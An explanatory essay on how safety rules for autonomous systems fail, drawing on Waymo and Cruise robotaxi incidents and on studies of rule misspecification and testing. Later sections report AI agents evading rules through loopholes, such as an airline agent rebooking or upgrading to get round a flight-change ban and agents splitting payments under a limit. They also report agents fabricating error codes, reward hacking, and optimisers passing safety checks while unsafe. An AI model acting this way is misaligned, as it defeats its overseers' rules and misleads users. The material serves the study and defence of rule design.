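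Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a single car, but it works badly when hundreds of cars need help at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute for a fleet of 800 cars. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and hardly any car waits. If a power cut makes each car ask after every 20 minutes of driving, the staff can keep only 400 cars moving, while the other 400 wait about 20 minutes each. These numbers are invented, but KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

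Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets might have required moving them in a particular order. A rule that treats each car separately can't produce such an order.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service earlier. This seems right, but the rule and the staffing are hard to separate, because a rule that makes a car wait for a person is safe only if someone is likely to answer soon.

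Waymo responded mostly by relaxing the procedure. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an alert. These changes deal with dark traffic lights, but cars can get stuck for other reasons. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused service in the city again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

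### When people stop checking

Many gates ask a person for approval instead of refusing an action. This avoids blocking safe actions, but it uses up the person's attention. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request is dangerous. Someone who approves every request without reading it is right 99.5% of the time and gets no warning before the dangerous one. This habit, known as *approval fatigue*, turns a strict rule into one that allows everything.

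The Riddle Books study suggests that making approval take more effort than refusal can help, but someone who had to explain 200 approvals a day would probably start pasting in the same explanation. Reducing the number of requests seems better. If the agent asked only 20 times a day and one request was still dangerous, each careful reading would be far more likely to catch it.

Operators may also switch off or weaken a strict rule, as Uber did when it delayed its test car's emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

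A strict rule can therefore protect people less than a lenient one. If unsafe actions are spread evenly over time, a strict gate that stops 98% of them while it is on, but is off half the time, stops only 49% overall. A more lenient gate that is always on might stop 90%.

### Letting one rule give way

If rules can conflict, experts can rank them in advance. In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed *rulebooks* for self-driving cars. A rulebook ranks its rules by priority, and each rule gives a score for how badly a planned path would break it. A program compares paths on the most important rule first and uses a less important rule only to choose between paths that tie on all the rules above it.

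Suppose the taxi's sensor fails on the railway crossing, and experts have ranked "never stop on a crossing" above "stop if a sensor fails".

| Plan | Time stopped on the crossing | Distance driven with a failed sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 60 seconds | 0 metres |
| Drive clear, then stop | 0 seconds | 10 metres |
| Drive back to the depot | 0 seconds | 3,000 metres |

The top rule eliminates the first plan. The lower rule then favours driving clear and stopping over returning to the depot, so it still limits the taxi's actions even though the taxi cannot fully obey it. The taxi always has a plan because one of the available plans must be at least as good as the rest.

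A strict ranking of rules lets a tiny breach of a higher rule outweigh a huge breach of a lower one. If a higher rule forbids stopping on a crossing, a self-driving taxi would drive on even when stopping there for a tenth of a second would prevent a collision that only a lower rule forbids. Experts can leave some rules unranked, but then the ranking may not determine what the taxi should do. They can also get the order wrong, which may be partly why Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes.

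Probabilistic thresholds are another way to avoid forbidding too much. The shield of Jansen and colleagues compares each action with the safest one available, so it cannot create new dead ends.

Suppose the taxi has a failed sensor, and stopping on the crossing carries a 4% risk of an accident while driving clear carries a 1% risk. A shield that allows only actions with up to twice the lowest available risk would make the taxi drive clear. On a quiet street, where stopping might carry a 0.1% risk and driving on 1%, the same shield would make it stop. One threshold therefore replaces both rules and the exception, but someone has to estimate the probabilities. The threshold also works only for harms that people can measure on the same scale. Experts couldn't use it to weigh privacy against faster replies, for example, but they could rank a privacy rule above a rule about speed.

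### When is refusing the cheaper mistake?

The usual defence of strict rules is that a wrongly blocked action costs little, while a wrongly allowed one may kill someone. Let p be the probability that an action is unsafe, H the harm if the agent takes an unsafe action, and B the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking is the better choice when

p·H > (1 − p)·B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H)

If H is 1,000 times B, the rule should block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. Blocking up to 999 safe actions to stop one unsafe action would be worthwhile.

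The argument works well for refunds, which a person can still issue later, but it fails when waiting is harmful. If an ambulance is stuck behind the taxi, B might be 200 times higher, which would raise the threshold from 0.1% to about 17%. Refusal can also be dangerous for a patient who needs insulin or a car in moving traffic.

A safety rule can also fail when each refusal does little harm by itself but many happen at once. One taxi waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but hundreds can delay a city's emergency services. The harm from waiting then depends on how many other agents are waiting, which a rule for a single car usually ignores. Engineers who tested the rule on one car at a time would underestimate that harm.

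The formula also assumes that blocking an action prevents the harm. If people approve every request or switch the rule off, the unsafe actions go ahead anyway. If they turn to a more dangerous alternative, a strict rule can increase the total harm. Waymo told KQED that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is right, a rule that cancels a robotaxi trip in ordinary conditions makes the journey more dangerous when the passenger takes a human-driven car instead.

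## What happens when a rule says something other than what its author meant?

A rule written to prevent a danger can fail to protect anyone because its wording covers something slightly different. This is harder to notice than a missing rule, because everyone involved believes the rule has dealt with the danger.

Suppose a hospital lets a learning agent control a patient's pain relief after surgery. Morphine and other opioids slow breathing, and an overdose can stop it. A nurse therefore wants the agent never to give more opioids to a patient whose breathing is failing. Each rule below is meant to express this, but each fails in a different way. The numbers are illustrative.

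| Error | Rule as written | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | No opioids below 4 breaths a minute | A healthy adult at rest takes about 12 to 20, so a patient taking 5 is already in danger |
| Measurable stand-in for the real concern | No opioids while blood oxygen is below 90% | If the patient is receiving extra oxygen, the reading can stay normal while breathing becomes dangerously slow |
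| Wrong time window | No opioids once breathing has been slow for ten minutes | The agent can keep giving doses during those ten minutes |
| Wrong scope | No morphine while breathing is slow | The agent can give fentanyl, another opioid |
| Wrong reading of the state | No opioids below 10 breaths a minute | The rule is right, but the sensor counts fidgeting as breaths |

A rule can also be backwards, like the telecom rule that blocked payment requests only when a bill was overdue. People tend to notice that kind of mistake quickly because it disrupts ordinary work. The five rules in the table, however, give the right answer for nearly every patient, so they could stay in use for years.

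*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a similar classification for rewards, which Pan and colleagues proposed in 2022. In a *misweighting* error, the reward gives the right concerns the wrong relative importance. In an *ontological* error, it measures something else in place of the concern, and in a *scope* error, it measures the concern in only some of the places where it matters. The list covers mistakes in writing a reward rather than in observing the world, so it leaves out wrong readings, which matter a great deal for safety rules.

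### From the nurse to the pump

Even the best rule in the table loses some of the nurse's meaning on its way to the machine:

1. **Expert.** The nurse judges breathing by how fast and how deep it is, and by how easily the patient wakes.
2. **Text.** She writes, "Do not give opioids to a patient who is breathing too slowly." Depth and wakefulness have already gone.
3. **Predicate.** An engineer turns "too slowly" into fewer than 10 breaths in the past minute. A patient who breathes at 18 a minute for 40 seconds and then stops for 20 has taken 12 breaths, so the agent may still give a dose. As with the drone that met its average limit despite a disastrous flight, the total hides the dangerous part.
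4. **Sensor.** Electrodes detect the chest moving. If something blocks the patient's throat, the chest can keep moving although no air gets in.
5. **Enforcement.** A gate checks each new dose before the pump delivers it. It does nothing about a continuous infusion that the agent started an hour ago.

Every step is reasonable, but the nurse probably saw only the sentence, and the engineer who programmed the gate may never have met a patient with a blocked airway.

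### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why the car had moved. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Exponent reconstructed these events:

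| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer away, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits the woman at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a fault in the wheel speeds and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

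After a collision, the software could make an emergency stop or pull over to the outermost lane, away from traffic. The response depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In this case, a side impact led to a milder response than a frontal one would have.

The car started moving because of two errors. Just before the impact, the car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to go, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. If either error had been avoided, the car would apparently have stayed where it was.

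Exponent found that the software's trouble recognising her as a pedestrian did not affect this choice, because in a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person. The designers had planned for doubt about what the car had hit, but apparently not about where the person or object was.

Pulling over protects people from other traffic, but when someone is under the car, the greater danger is the car's own movement. Cruise at first defended the manoeuvre, telling Route Fifty that its cars are designed to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision (*California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount*, 2023). Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this term only means a stable stop, and that the standard defining it makes no claim about safety. The term also describes the car's final state, whereas the woman was endangered by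 the car's movement before it stopped. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) concluded that the manoeuvre raised the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

The car could have kept going for up to 100 feet, but it stopped sooner because the woman's body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A rule about faulty equipment limited the harm, though the car never detected that it was dragging someone.

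Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) locates the defect in the collision-detection software, which Cruise updated. Cruise said the new version would have kept the car still. Koopman argues for a different rule, under which a car that has been in a collision should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car, and has briefly waited for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

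Koopman's rule seems safer because it doesn't depend on the software correctly identifying what the car has just hit. The drawback is that the stopped car blocks a lane, and he suggests that public criticism of stalled robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way. Many of Waymo's cars did get stuck waiting for remote staff during the San Francisco power cut. But collisions are far rarer than dark traffic lights, so having cars wait after each one would add little to the staff's work.

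Outsiders can correct a bad rule only if they learn what it did. According to NHTSA, the written report Cruise filed the day after the crash left out the dragging, although Cruise had given the agency a video that included it. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).

### How an optimiser finds the gap

A nurse who followed the blood-oxygen rule would still notice a patient who was barely breathing. An agent trained to reduce pain might not, and it earns more reward by giving more morphine. If it also controls the oxygen supply, it can turn up the oxygen to keep the reading above 90% and then give more morphine. This never breaks the rule, and the agent can learn to do it through training without understanding the rule.

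*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines *safety hacking* as a system choosing an output that passes a learned safety check but is unsafe. The system doesn't have to intend to get round the check. Producing nothing because no output passes doesn't count as safety hacking.

The more plans a system searches, the more likely it is to choose an unsafe one that passes the check. Suppose 1% of the plans that pass are unsafe, and that unsafe plans always score higher on the task than safe ones. If the system picks the highest-scoring of N plans that passed, its choice is unsafe whenever at least one of the N is unsafe, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

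| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

In practice, unsafe plans won't always score higher, so the rise will usually be slower. If the score were unrelated to safety, the chance would stay at 1% however many plans the system compared.

Even a blind search such as simulated evolution can find gaps between a rule and its author's intent. In 2011, while preparing an experiment, researchers tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. They tested each mutation in a separate environment and rejected any that sped up reproduction. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and not reproduce there. When the researchers removed the clues that identified the test, the organisms evolved to hold back their reproduction at random, so some passed by luck.

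A learned rule can have the same weakness. In a 2017 experiment, an agent played the video game Road Runner, where it could score more by getting killed near the end of the first level and playing it again. To block this, researchers trained a neural network on human decisions. The network failed in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent learned to get itself killed there.

### Agents that obey the words

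Language-model agents can find loopholes by reasoning about a written policy. Anthropic describes a clear case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it released in November 2025. The benchmark τ²-bench expects its airline agent to obey the ban on changing basic-economy flights by refusing such requests. The model found two ways to help the customer anyway:

- It cancelled the booking and made a new one, treating this as different from a modification.
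- It upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allows, and then changed the flights, which the policy allows for that cabin. It could also move the customer back down afterwards.

Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, and the behaviour appeared in several versions during development. The behaviour lowered the model's scores. It stopped when the testers reworded the policy to say that the aim was to prevent any route to a modification.

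Whether the upgrade defeats the rule depends on the rule's purpose, which the original policy left out. If the airline wants people to pay more for flexibility, a customer who buys a more expensive ticket and then changes the flight has done what the airline wanted. Anthropic called this route "legitimate" when it announced the model. Downgrading the ticket afterwards is harder to defend, because the customer might then get the flexibility without paying for it.

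In the same example, fixing one error would create another. The gate that NOMOS built for this desk wrongly blocked cabin upgrades. If an engineer corrected that mistake, customers could also upgrade and then change flights. To allow upgrades but prevent that sequence, the gate would have to record what kind of ticket the customer started with.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern with money. In several instances, agents that could not make a prohibited transfer split it into smaller ones that the rules permitted. The task was ordinary, and nobody had asked them to evade the rules. Under a limit of $1,000 per payment, for example, an agent could move $3,000 in three payments. The rule's scope is too narrow because it limits each payment, while its author cares about the total. A daily limit would prevent this if the gate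 kept a running total.

These two reports establish that agents do this without encouragement, but they describe examples and can't tell an operator how often to expect it.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) is designed to distinguish models that exploit a loophole from those that merely read a rule too literally. In one scenario, a model has the goal of keeping as many gold rings as possible but must comply with its user, who asks for "some" of them. Giving up one ring literally satisfies the request, though the user almost certainly wanted more. The test is whether the model interprets the same words differently when a loophole would serve its goal. If it takes "some" to mean one only when that helps it keep more rings, it is exploiting the ambiguity rather than reading the word literally every time.

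The researchers gave the model its conflicting goal, which makes the test cleaner but less like ordinary work. In practice, the conflict more often comes from the job itself, as when an agent is trying to satisfy a customer whose request it must refuse under the policy.

Sometimes an agent can follow all its written rules only by lying, which nobody thought to forbid. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, examines such cases. An agent might have to stay in character, keep internal data private and never send the customer elsewhere. If the company's database then fails, the agent can't help, explain why or refer the customer to someone who can. Because it is a language model, it can nearly always still produce a reply, whereas conflicting rules in a shield leave a robot with no permitted action. The researchers found that these language agents made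 things up, such as error codes, and kept doing so once they had started.

According to the paper, a single failure would cause the problem in any deployment with this combination of rules. An experiment can't show that about every deployment, but the operator can easily remedy the problem by adding a response that is always permitted, such as "I can't help with this at the moment."

### How this differs from ordinary reward hacking

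In *reward hacking*, an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The usual example is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its cameras, which no rule forbids. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward, so constraint violations and reward hacking need separate attention.

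One way to tell them apart is to ask what the agent would do without the constraint. The cleaning robot would still switch off its cameras, but the hospital agent would have no reason to turn up the oxygen, the banking agent would make one large transfer, and the airline agent would simply change the flight. These last three agents take detours only because a rule blocks the direct route. An unexplained detour in an agent's records is therefore worth investigating even when the agent has broken no rule.

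### Catching the errors before the agent does

The author of a rule can check it by looking at cases it allows and cases it refuses. Cases on which two versions of the rule disagree make a better test than randomly chosen patients, most of whom are breathing well and would reveal little about the blood-oxygen rule. For example, a patient with a blood-oxygen reading of 97% and 6 breaths a minute passes the blood-oxygen rule but fails the breathing rule, and a nurse should see at once which is right. Asking her to choose between two answers may also counter people's tendency to approve bad rules.

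This works best for finding problems with thresholds, stand-ins and scope. It can't reveal a faulty sensor, because the nurse has to take the numbers in each example as true. It also misses detours like the oxygen trick unless the examples show whole sequences of actions.

A replay test like the one that exposed the backwards telecom rule is likely to miss errors that matter only in rare situations. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations. It estimated that its software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the time of the crash, its cars had driven a little over five million miles. On that estimate, the chance of finding at least one such collision in five million miles of records is between 5% and 39%.

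Replaying old records can also repeat a wrong reading. If a record contains "side impact", the rule will appear to have worked unless someone watches the video. Old records also cannot contain a trick that only a new agent would try. For example, hospital records may hold no case of anyone raising the oxygen to give more morphine.

**Altered rules.** In *mutation testing*, programmers check their tests by deliberately making small changes to a program. If the tests still pass, they are too weak to detect that kind of mistake. Suppose the correct rule is "no opioids below 10 breaths a minute". The basic tests consist of two morphine requests, one for a patient at 6 breaths, which should be refused, and one for a patient at 16, which should be allowed. The fuller set adds patients at 9 and 10 breaths, and a request for fentanyl at 6.

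| Deliberate change | Do the basic tests notice? | Does the fuller set notice? |
|---|---|---|
| "Below 10" becomes "above 10" | Yes | Yes |
| 10 becomes 8 | No | Yes, at 9 breaths |
| 10 becomes 14 | No | Yes, at 10 breaths |
| "Opioids" becomes "morphine" | No | Yes, with fentanyl |

Ravindran and Deochake did something similar on a larger scale by removing whole groups of rules from their gate. Their 20 scenarios exposed the loss, but deleting a group of rules is a much cruder change than moving a threshold from 10 to 8, so this is weak evidence of whether the scenarios would catch small mistakes.

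Mutation testing shows how thorough the tests are, but not whether the rule is correct. Someone still has to supply the right answer for each test, and an author who wrongly believes that the safe threshold is 10 will write tests that confirm it. Making small changes to a rule about breathing rate also won't reveal that the rule omits the depth of each breath.

A program can search for counterexamples, which are behaviours that obey the rule and still cause harm. For the blood-oxygen rule, it would look for a sequence of doses and oxygen settings that keeps the reading above 90% while breathing falls below a threshold such as 6 breaths a minute. Given a realistic simulation of the patient, it should find that extra oxygen can keep the reading high while breathing slows. A language model can search for counterexamples to written policies if someone asks it to get a forbidden result without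 breaking any stated rule. The airline benchmark produced two such counterexamples by accident.

The search needs a definition of harm separate from the rule. If the engineers also defined harm as a low blood-oxygen reading, the program would find nothing wrong. The program also can't find dangers that the simulation leaves out. For example, simulating a pedestrian standing upright in front of a Cruise car would not have exposed the fault. Cruise says the problem could arise when a person is low on the ground in the car's path, so the simulation would have to include that situation and reproduce how the car's body blocks its own sensors.

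Wrong readings are the hardest of the five errors for all these methods to catch, because most tests rely on the description of the state being correct. The practical check is a second, independent measurement. A hospital can measure the carbon dioxide that a patient breathes out, which shows whether air is moving as well as the chest. The Cruise car also had a second source, a left camera that showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not keep track of them. A rule that kept the car still whenever its sensor readings conflicted about a person's location might have stopped it from moving, if the software had compared those readings.
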